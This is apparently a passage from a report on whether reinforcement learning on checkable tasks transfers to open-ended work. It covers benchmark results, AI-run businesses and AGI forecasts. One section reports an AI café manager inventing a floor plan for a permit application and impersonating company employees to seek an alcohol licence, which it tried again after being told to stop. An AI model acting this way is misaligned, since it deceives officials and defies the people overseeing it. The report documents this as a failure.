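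The mathematical model simplifies a great deal. In practice, training stops long before unused strategies reach a probability of zero, and language models make mistakes carrying out good plans. The mathematical model also explains results more easily than it predicts them, because nobody can list a language model's strategies for a legal question in advance or measure which ones math training favours. It can't represent the discovery of a new strategy either, because it assumes a fixed library of strategies. It therefore shows that RL could produce the observed pattern without inventing strategies, but it doesn't rule out that RL sometimes invents them.

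### New abilities or better selection?

Since April 2025, researchers have disputed whether RL ever adds abilities to a model. That month, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that current methods only make a model better at selecting among solutions it could already produce. The paper's main measure is Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Models trained with RL beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

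Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In a test covering only two problems, they also found that the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more likely outputs. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new.

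The results of Cheng and colleagues support both sides. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem, separately from the attempts used for their other scores. The table shows how math training affected Pass@1 and Pass@1,024, in percent. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
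|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME results are weak evidence for either side. Each test has 30 questions, and each change for Qwen is a difference of only two questions. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model failed to solve two questions that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Those successes could have been luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on six AIME questions that it rarely solved. For five of them, at least one correct answer came with sound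 reasoning.

BoxNet is harder to solve by luck, and both models solved many more of its 100 problems after math training. On one problem, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and 749 afterward. But the base model may already have had the strategy and used it very rarely. If it used the strategy once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 would include it only about 10% of the time. If training raised that rate to 1%, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include it. Pass@N would then rise sharply even though the model had gained no new strategy.

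Other researchers find that the amount and order of training matter. According to Cheng and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that prolonged RL can let a model solve more problems, with the largest gains where the base model solves few. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Similarly, in the star-network experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, practice on medium-sized networks made the large ones learnable.

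The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the base model can, strictly speaking, already produce almost any solution. A researcher who allows a thousand attempts will count a 0.1% success rate as an existing ability, but a user who wants one good answer will not. The user's view is more useful in fields without a grader, because nobody can search a thousand business plans for the good one. If training on checkable tasks makes the good plan the likely first answer, that training is valuable even if the model has learned nothing new.

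The dispute also affects how companies should improve a model in a new field. If RL mainly selects among skills the model already has, training on mathematics can help with contracts only if the model learned to analyse them in pre-training and the habits that mathematics training reinforces also suit contracts. Careful checking of each step might carry over, while a preference for one definite answer could do harm. A company would then gain more from better pre-training data or from training the model to imitate experts than from more math problems. If RL can build new skills, such as planning over many steps, long training on checkable tasks could produce abilities that no document in the pre-training data demonstrates.

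Modest transfer can also make direct training possible. Qwen originally averaged 3.8% on BoxNet. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail on a typical problem about 73% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from the group. Math training raised the average to 9.9%, at which all eight would fail about 43% of the time. Training on BoxNet itself would therefore begin with about twice as many groups GRPO can learn from.

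### Why frontier models don't settle the question

The most capable models have had far more RL than any of these, but their developers keep most details of the training secret. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research writes long reports that have no answer key, and readers can't tell from the reports whether it was trained on whole reports or only on the separate skills behind them. If Lambert is right that training improved only the separate skills, then skill from shorter, more checkable tasks carried over to open-ended work. But if OpenAI also rewarded whole reports, for instance by having a model grade them against rubrics, their quality comes at least partly from direct training.

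Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in unrelated subjects, but this doesn't show that improvement in one subject spreads to the rest. When a company releases a new model, it has often changed several things at once. It may have used more computing power in pre-training, which helps in every subject, and bought training environments in a dozen fields. Either would make scores rise together even if nothing learned in one field helped in another.

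The controlled experiments are a reason for caution, because math training alone did not raise all scores. Qwen got worse on six of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma got worse on ten. Companies can repair such damage before release, as DeepSeek did when it followed R1's reasoning training with a stage that also covered general requests. Outsiders then see only a finished model that looks good at everything, not the effect of the math training by itself.

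Timing also doesn't distinguish transfer from direct training, because companies were extending RL itself to many other fields between late 2025 and mid-2026. Someone who had seen little improvement outside mathematics and code in 2025, and much more by mid-2026, would have good reason to revise their view of how broadly AI was improving. They shouldn't revise their view of transfer on that basis, since direct training in those fields would have produced the same improvement.

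Knowing which explanation is right matters most for fields that still lack a grader. A company could find out by training two copies of its best model, one on all its environments and the other on all except those from law, and asking lawyers to compare the models' work blind. None of the experiments described here did this with a frontier model.

Small academic models are useful because researchers know what went into their additional training and can change one thing at a time. Experiments on them show that RL in one field can help or hurt performance in others, and that the direction can depend on the model, the data and the order of training. They are much weaker evidence of how large these effects are in frontier models, because the trained models in the main transfer experiments had 4 to 14 billion parameters and most learned from only one or two fields.

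Larger models might transfer more skill, because they know more strategies and companies train them on a far wider range of tasks. Variety also helped the small model in the *RESYN* experiment. But some of the improvement in small base models probably comes from learning to format their answers or to reason at greater length, and a model that has already had extensive training may have little left to gain from either.

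Transfer to other fields is also harder to extrapolate than progress in the field a model is trained on. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing used. The curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

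## How well current systems do open-ended work

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model learned a skill through transfer or through direct training, but they can test how well it does the work. Outside mathematics and programming, the tests range from completing single office tasks with full instructions to running a real shop for months. Models now beat professionals on nearly all of the most clearly specified tasks when other models judge the results, but they still lose money when they run a business.

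### Single tasks with complete instructions

One task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is to draw a one-page stage plan as the technician for a touring band. The request lists the microphones and speakers that each of the five musicians needs, and even specifies the direction in which to number the speakers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives this example in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

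*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks and supplied the necessary files. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

An expert in the same occupation graded each answer by comparing it with a professional's work. The two were unlabeled, but style may still have identified some models, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour, and OpenAI collected nine per task for each model. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

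In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Wiblin puts the best models' outright wins at about 40%. Most models lost mainly because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Some of these faults were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by prompting it to check its files before submitting them.

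The appearance of the work may also have influenced the experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide presentations. But plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, so the format may not be the cause of the gap.

Expert grading is too slow to repeat for every new model, so Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks with model judges. Its ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 points. According to a secondary account, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 1818, a lead of 818 points:

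chance that the human's work wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(818/400)) ≈ 0.9%

This figure is estimated from ratings that combine many pairings, not counted directly. Wiblin gives a more cautious figure of under 5%, which means Fable 5 won or tied over 95% of the time. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model had won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons with professionals.

By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order could easily change. Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by giving a DeepSeek model 1600 points, so the scores no longer measure how far models are from professionals. The tasks are public, so developers could train on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put more weight on private tests in its overall index to prevent gaming.

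Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't show that a model can do a whole job, because the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Each prompt also states what needs doing, so the model doesn't have to work that out. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less of that context, its performance fell.

### Finding the task in a pile of files

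Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that is closer to ordinary office work. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote 91 tasks within four projects that each last several weeks. An AI system may have to produce a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of files, some of which contradict one another. The email and Slack archives contain more than 28,500 messages.

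When the test came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The 3% is so low partly because missing one criterion fails the whole task. If a task had 20 criteria and a model had an 84% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time (0.84^20). With a 97% chance, it would meet all of them 54% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real mistakes tend to cluster, but a modest improvement in accuracy on each criterion could produce a sudden jump in completed tasks.

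Having to search through a messy archive of files explains only part of the remaining difficulty. Models in the strongest group met about 40% of the criteria that required five or more files, but still only about 55% of those that required just the instructions. They often overlooked requirements, including ones that appeared only in the files. Weaker models more often missed the relevant files altogether or submitted nothing usable.

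Some of the work is harder in this test than in an office, because the model can't ask a colleague what a request means or look anything up online. In other ways the test is easier than a real project. Each task is a separate attempt, and in later weeks the model may receive a standard version of the earlier work, so its own mistakes don't accumulate. The launch results include no human score, and a consultant working alone might also miss some criteria.

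In Artificial Analysis' newer *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ratings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811 points, while Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1653. By the Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 71% of comparisons between the two. The ratings don't measure how many tasks the newer models complete in full, so the 3% may already be out of date.

### When models grade models

Both sets of ratings depend on model judges, which developers also use to reward models in training. A model may therefore score well partly because it has learned what such judges rate highly. The same concern applies to the HealthBench results.

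Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own family of models. In AA-Briefcase, either Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash decides each comparison of analysis and presentation. This dilutes a preference that only Claude has, but not one that all three share. Meta's experiment with sections of research papers showed that shared preferences are a real possibility.

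A rough calculation shows how strong such a preference would have to be to explain the GDPval result. Suppose experts would prefer the model's work on half the tasks. The judges decide a share *s* of tasks by a style that only the model's work has, and decide the rest as experts would:

reported win rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5

For bias alone to produce a reported rate of 95%, style would have to settle nine tasks out of ten. That seems too many, and the models have probably improved a lot. A weaker bias could still inflate the rate. If experts would otherwise prefer the model's work 80% of the time but style settled half the tasks, the reported rate would be 90%.

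Wiblin also argues that the improvement must be real, because less than a year earlier model judges still preferred the human work. But the judges have changed since then, and developers have used model judges in training, which weakens his argument.

Experts could check the result by regrading the 220 public tasks once for a leading model, which would take a little over 220 hours. The Remote Labor Index already relies on human graders, who compare AI and human work on real projects from freelancing platforms, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Another option is to choose office work that a program can check. In AutomationBench-AA, described by Artificial Analysis, models carry out 657 tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program then checks the final records, and a model that breaks a rule gets no credit for the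 task.

### Running a business

A business owner has to choose what to work on and may wait months to see the results. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 in mid-2026. The test's creators estimate that a good human player could make more than $60,000.

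Some of that difference comes from the game itself. The best strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their goods for almost nothing and then stock only products with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models did worse because developers had trained them to behave more ethically, and the game rewards ruthless tactics. But the models also rarely stopped to work out how to make the most money, which a sensible human player would do.

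The AI Village gives models projects in the real world, such as raising money or organising an event. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Early models forgot what they were doing and needed human help. Newer ones are much better but spend too long planning. The models have achieved little overall, but their rate of improvement can't be measured from these results because the models, projects and software kept changing and there is no human team to compare them with.

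Andon Labs has gone further by putting models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the AI manager of the café, arranged electricity and broadband and hired two baristas, whom it supervises through Slack. By July 2026 the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

Mona sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food and coffee, leaving the café without any. It bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. It invented the café's floor plan for an outdoor seating permit. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

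The shop in San Francisco works about as well. Its AI manager, Luna, handles daily operations fairly competently but does almost no long-term strategic planning. Luna also bought too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

Wiblin attributes most of the shop's decline to San Francisco rents and notes that most new cafés run by people fail too. A falling balance may also partly reflect one-time purchases of stock and equipment. Each city had only one business, with no similar business run by people for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the loss a good manager would have avoided. But high rents and startup costs don't explain the invented floor plan or the impersonation.

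These mistakes might matter less if the models learned from them. A new café owner may also order badly in the first month, but can be expected to do better by the sixth. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve in this way by having them play the same long strategy board game repeatedly. They start out reasonably well but have shown little or no improvement with practice.

Luna may neglect strategy because feedback on it is slow, or because AI companies have prioritized other skills. Wiblin notes that the companies prefer to work on skills where models already match or exceed people, so the weakness doesn't prove that current training methods can't teach strategy.

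### Choosing what to research

AI research includes a lot of programming, so it helps to assess the engineering separately from the choice of what to study. According to Wiblin, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. The company also tested Claude Mythos's judgement by looking back at points where its researchers had chosen a direction and asking what the model would have suggested.

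Mythos suggested a better direction than the researchers' own in 64% of the cases where they thought they had chosen badly, but in only 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI models that knew how the work had turned out judged which direction was better.

The 64% sounds impressive, but if a direction is known to have failed, many alternatives would beat it. A research group doesn't know in advance which of its choices are mistakes. If the researchers choose badly in a share *q* of cases, then:

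share of cases where the model's suggestion is better = 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

If they choose badly 30% of the time, the model's suggestion is better in about 33% of cases. It would be better in more than half only if they chose badly more than 68% of the time. This assumes that the selected cases are typical, which is doubtful because Anthropic picked them by hand.

The model could still be valuable as an adviser. In the same example, it would offer a better direction in 19 of every 100 decisions where the researchers would have gone wrong. To benefit, they would have to recognise those suggestions among the many that were no better than their own.

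*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole projects by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, though the failures match Anthropic's finding that models are further ahead in programming than in research judgement.

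In a larger experiment in October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta had an agent create benchmarks for other AI research agents. The agent, which used Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks, tested models on them and revised the tasks, for ten rounds. A task can be difficult just because it is broken, so model judges also checked whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful.

The researchers varied how much direction a person gave at the start of each run. Some runs received one sentence about what to test, and others received detailed instructions and a selected list of sources. One benchmark tested whether a model could tell if an author's reply had answered a reviewer's criticism, and the other tested whether it could avoid proposing research ideas that had already failed. The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores on the finished benchmarks. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

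| Human direction | Replies to reviewers | Failed research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Without any direction, the agent chose its own topic and produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. Detailed direction greatly improved the benchmark on replies but improved the one on failed ideas much less. Because the detailed instructions came with selected sources, the experiment can't separate the effect of human judgement from that of better material. The result without direction also comes from a single run on a different topic.

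The judges found that the supporting files in one draft gave away the answers. Another draft used textbook programming errors that models had probably memorised. A third cited a book chapter, but the agent had saved only the home page of a university website. Muse Spark 1.1 both produced and judged the drafts, so it could recognise at least some of the faults in its own work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to exploit this kind of generation-verification gap. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

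### Is the gap closing?

Models do tidy work better than messy work, and they have improved at both. It is harder to tell where they are improving faster, and Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects. If performance on messy work is catching up, whole jobs may be automated soon after single tasks are. If it is falling behind, models could become superhuman at well-specified tasks and still need a person to decide what to do.

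The existing results can't settle it, because they use different units.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% wins or ties | Over 95% wins or ties | A professional's work on each task |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 3% of tasks fully complete | None in the launch results |
| Vending-Bench 2 | About $1,000 | About $10,000 | Over $60,000 (estimate) |
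| Café in Stockholm | $18,000 in the bank | $2,000 in the bank | None |

Whether AI systems seem to have improved faster at tidy work (GDPval) or messy work (Vending-Bench 2) depends on how progress is measured. GDPval's score doubled while the vending machine's final balance rose tenfold, which suggests faster progress on messy work. But as a share of the estimated human result, the balance rose only from about 2% to 17%. That gain of 15 percentage points, compared with at least 47 on GDPval, suggests faster progress on tidy work. Both calculations are correct, but a win rate can't exceed 100% while a bank balance has no upper limit, and nobody knows how many dollars of vending income should equal one point on GDPval.

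Human working time, which METR already uses for software, has limits as a common unit because tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours. AA-Briefcase has two to five tasks per simulated week, so each would take one to two and a half days if they filled the week. That difference in length hardly explains why models win almost every comparison on GDPval but almost never meet all the criteria on AA-Briefcase. Much of the gap comes from how each test defines success. Measuring a time horizon also requires a task with an end and a clear rule for success, and running a café has neither.

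Epoch AI notes that METR's measure closely tracked an index combining many benchmarks until the measure reached its upper limit. But most benchmarks contain fairly narrow tasks, so this is weak evidence of how well models do whole jobs. Models have also improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on, which suggests some flexibility beyond their training. It is unclear how far that flexibility extends to work that is hard to check. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

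A fairer comparison would keep the task and the grader the same and change only how messy the work is. AA-Briefcase comes closest, because it applies the same kind of criteria to facts in the instructions and facts scattered across files. Artificial Analysis found that pass rates fell for every group of models as the number of necessary files rose, but fell less for the strongest models. This is limited evidence that the gap narrows as models improve, because it compares models at one point in time and covers only finding and combining information. Researchers could test the trend by repeating the comparison on each new generation of models, and could test other kinds of messiness by withholding part of the instructions or letting the client change the request halfway through.

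## What forecasters conclude, and a forecast worked domain by domain

Nobody has measured whether models are catching up on messy work, so forecasters have to guess. Wiblin reports that some people in the AI industry expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2028, while others think it is 15 to 25 years away. He attributes the disagreement to four open questions: how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current models lack some essential ability that current methods can hardly train, how far RL on checkable tasks improves other work, and whether automating AI research would speed it up much while computing power stays scarce.

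In 2025, Toner asked how far reinforcement learning would extend beyond math, science and programming. Wiblin thinks outsiders still know very little about the answer, although AI companies may know more from unpublished experiments. Much of the disagreement is about rewards or transfer. Some of it arises because forecasters use "automated" to mean very different things.

### Will more kinds of work get graders?

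Toner guessed that developers would find automatic graders for some new fields, but only for a small share of what people want AI to do. She expected skills to carry over well enough that modest, hand-made sets of tasks would produce excellent results in many more fields. Each field might still need hundreds or thousands of examples, and she didn't know how broad a field would be. One set might cover everything a personal assistant does, or a company might need separate sets for booking flights, scheduling meetings and preparing a morning briefing.

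That difference affects the cost. At $500 per task, which is within the range Barber and Denain reported, 1,000 tasks for one field would cost $500,000. At that rate, a company could cover 100 broad fields for $50 million, but 10,000 narrow ones would cost $5 billion.

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors were more optimistic about graders in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research. In a passage that Toner quotes, the scenario relies on iterated distillation and amplification. A model first gets extra time, tools or help from copies of itself, so that it produces better work than it normally would. Developers then train it to produce work of that quality directly, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. In mathematics and programming, an outside check can confirm that the amplified answer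 is better. In the scenario, models become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a finished piece of work, for the cycle to improve many other skills.

That forecast depends on a judge that stays reliable throughout training. In the experiments with rubrics, rewards kept rising after answer quality had begun to fall. A stronger judge reduced the damage, so the experiments are more evidence against using weaker judges than against the forecast.

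Developers might also extend training to more tasks by splitting them into parts. The LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that more tasks are checkable than people think, if you include checks on their parts and on how the parts combine. For the memo on entering a new market, developers could check the figures this way, but not the decision itself.

In Interconnects, by contrast, Lambert saw a clearer path back to rewards based on human preferences than towards rewards based on results that are ever rarer and slower to arrive. He reasoned that several solutions to a programming task may work, and someone with taste has to say which is best.

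### Will skill spread without them?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is almost certain that AI will manage tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. His reason is that he already sees substantial transfer from checkable tasks to others. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he gave a 90% chance to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to uncertainty about hard-to-verify tasks and the other half to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan.

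Amodei argues from the history of pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and models began to do things nobody had specifically trained them to do. He thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks, so a company doesn't need to build an environment for every skill.

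The analogy is incomplete because a broader sample of the web brought novels, strategy memos and laboratory reports into pre-training, whereas RL can use only tasks that have some kind of grader. Adding environments broadens the training but still leaves out the work Amodei is least sure about. He also gave no measurements of transfer, and his company sells the models.

Ryan Greenblatt's experiments in early 2026 are less encouraging. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI agents working almost unaided on two software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research problem whose results a computer could easily score, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were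 bad at finding ideas and at choosing which ones to pursue. People had already optimised what the agents were trying to improve, which left less room for progress, but the contrast suggests that easy checking is not enough when the work depends on good ideas.

Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. A company can train the model on the task, and the finished model can write tests and keep fixing its mistakes as it works. He thinks models are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only the developer can check during training, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can check easily is smaller. If he is right, much of programming's lead comes from checks the model can run while it works, and a better reward in training would not give it the same advantage in a field where it can't test its own work.

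Greenblatt also finds that models have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these improve more slowly than their general agentic ability. Taste seems to come from pre-training or from RL in the field itself, and doesn't seem to transfer well between fields. This contradicts Amodei's optimism about transfer, though Greenblatt is reporting impressions from his own projects. There is also some evidence against Greenblatt's view, as preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. But those tests used checkable tasks, where RL can train taste most easily.

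### What would count as automation?

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that companies can train many skills into a model, but doubts that this will automate jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner at which a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a worker does a hundred such tasks a day, many of them specific to the employer. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each of these tasks.

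Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance to use Excel is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do whole jobs is not close. One reply is that it's more efficient to teach common tools once than to have every copy learn them separately. Patel agrees about tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

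A commenter defending *AI 2027* gave a more ambitious reply, arguing that a large group of AI copies could notice that it lacked a skill, build the training environments and update itself. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The commenter conceded that the group couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

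Patel reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that does about 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Amodei distinguishes several milestones in programming alone. The first is AI writing 90% of the lines of code, and the second is writing all of them. The next is doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, followed by doing all of today's tasks. Even then, he says, engineers could move on to managing the work, and a 90% fall in demand for them would come later.

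Other forecasters compare the value of AI with that of people instead of requiring AI to replace people completely. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Similarly, Greenblatt says a field reaches "parity" when firing everyone in it would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020, though people may still contribute. He gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation, meaning that firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%.

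The most recent forecast in the table comes from *Quickly, There's No Time*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 in response to a METR report.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | December 2025 | AI does about 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely | Within ten to twenty years |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years |
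| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in the wider AI industry and in warfare | Median late 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, possibly mid-2030s |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence that fully automates AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

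Several of these forecasts could come true together. An AI company might prefer AI to its programmers in 2028, and most office jobs might still need people in 2040.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasters have tended to expect too much from transfer and too little from training on software. In early 2025, many people in the industry hoped that RL on mathematics and code would also improve models' performance on messier tasks, as training them to follow instructions had done. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how that hope faded when the new models were much better at logic and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin he expected AGI later than before because a possible route to very rapid progress had closed. During 2025, the AGI forecast on the prediction site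 Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

Useful agents arrived anyway, around the end of the year, and Wiblin attributes them to direct training on agents' tasks. His explanation fits Toner's guess fairly well, and the market in copies of single office programs resembles the narrower version of that guess, although outsiders can't see how many examples each skill required.

Even specialists underestimated progress on software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reviews forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. By February, the software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Greenblatt had expected models to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. He now estimates that they can handle such tasks at around 20 times the length of METR's.

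Amodei's best-known prediction shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. In 2025 he said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and in February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Wiblin cites a later Anthropic figure of 80% of merged code, which is code the company has accepted into its products. The two figures may count different things. Amodei calls the share of lines written by AI a very weak criterion, and says people wrongly took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

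*AI 2027* has been roughly right about programming, though somewhat early. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By January 2026, the team expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which summarizes a Guardian report. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

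In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It considered the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", accurate. It considered the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

The same update includes a simple forecast that shows how much depends on one uncertain number. It assumes that the extra speed programmers gain from AI grows exponentially:

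months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and put the automated coder in May 2028. The wait falls to about 13 months if the current speed-up is 4 times, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, and rises to 44 months if it is 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

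The project's full model can use coding speed-up, METR's time horizons or AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates. That agreement is some reassurance about programming, but it is weak evidence about open-ended work, because two of the measures concern software and much of the third does too. Lifland also suspects that a shortage of data could delay progress, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

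METR's November report led forecasters to revise their views again. According to Zvi, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi agrees with the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He thinks much of the change was overdue, because AI companies had already described their internal progress.

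Patel's record is mixed. In December 2025 he argued that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low for models with human abilities. He predicted that it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, without the automation of all knowledge work. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue is growing faster than Patel predicted, even though Wiblin saw no progress on learning from experience, which Patel considers essential. Patel may still be right about automating whole jobs, but models can evidently become very valuable without doing so.

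### How rewards and transfer combine

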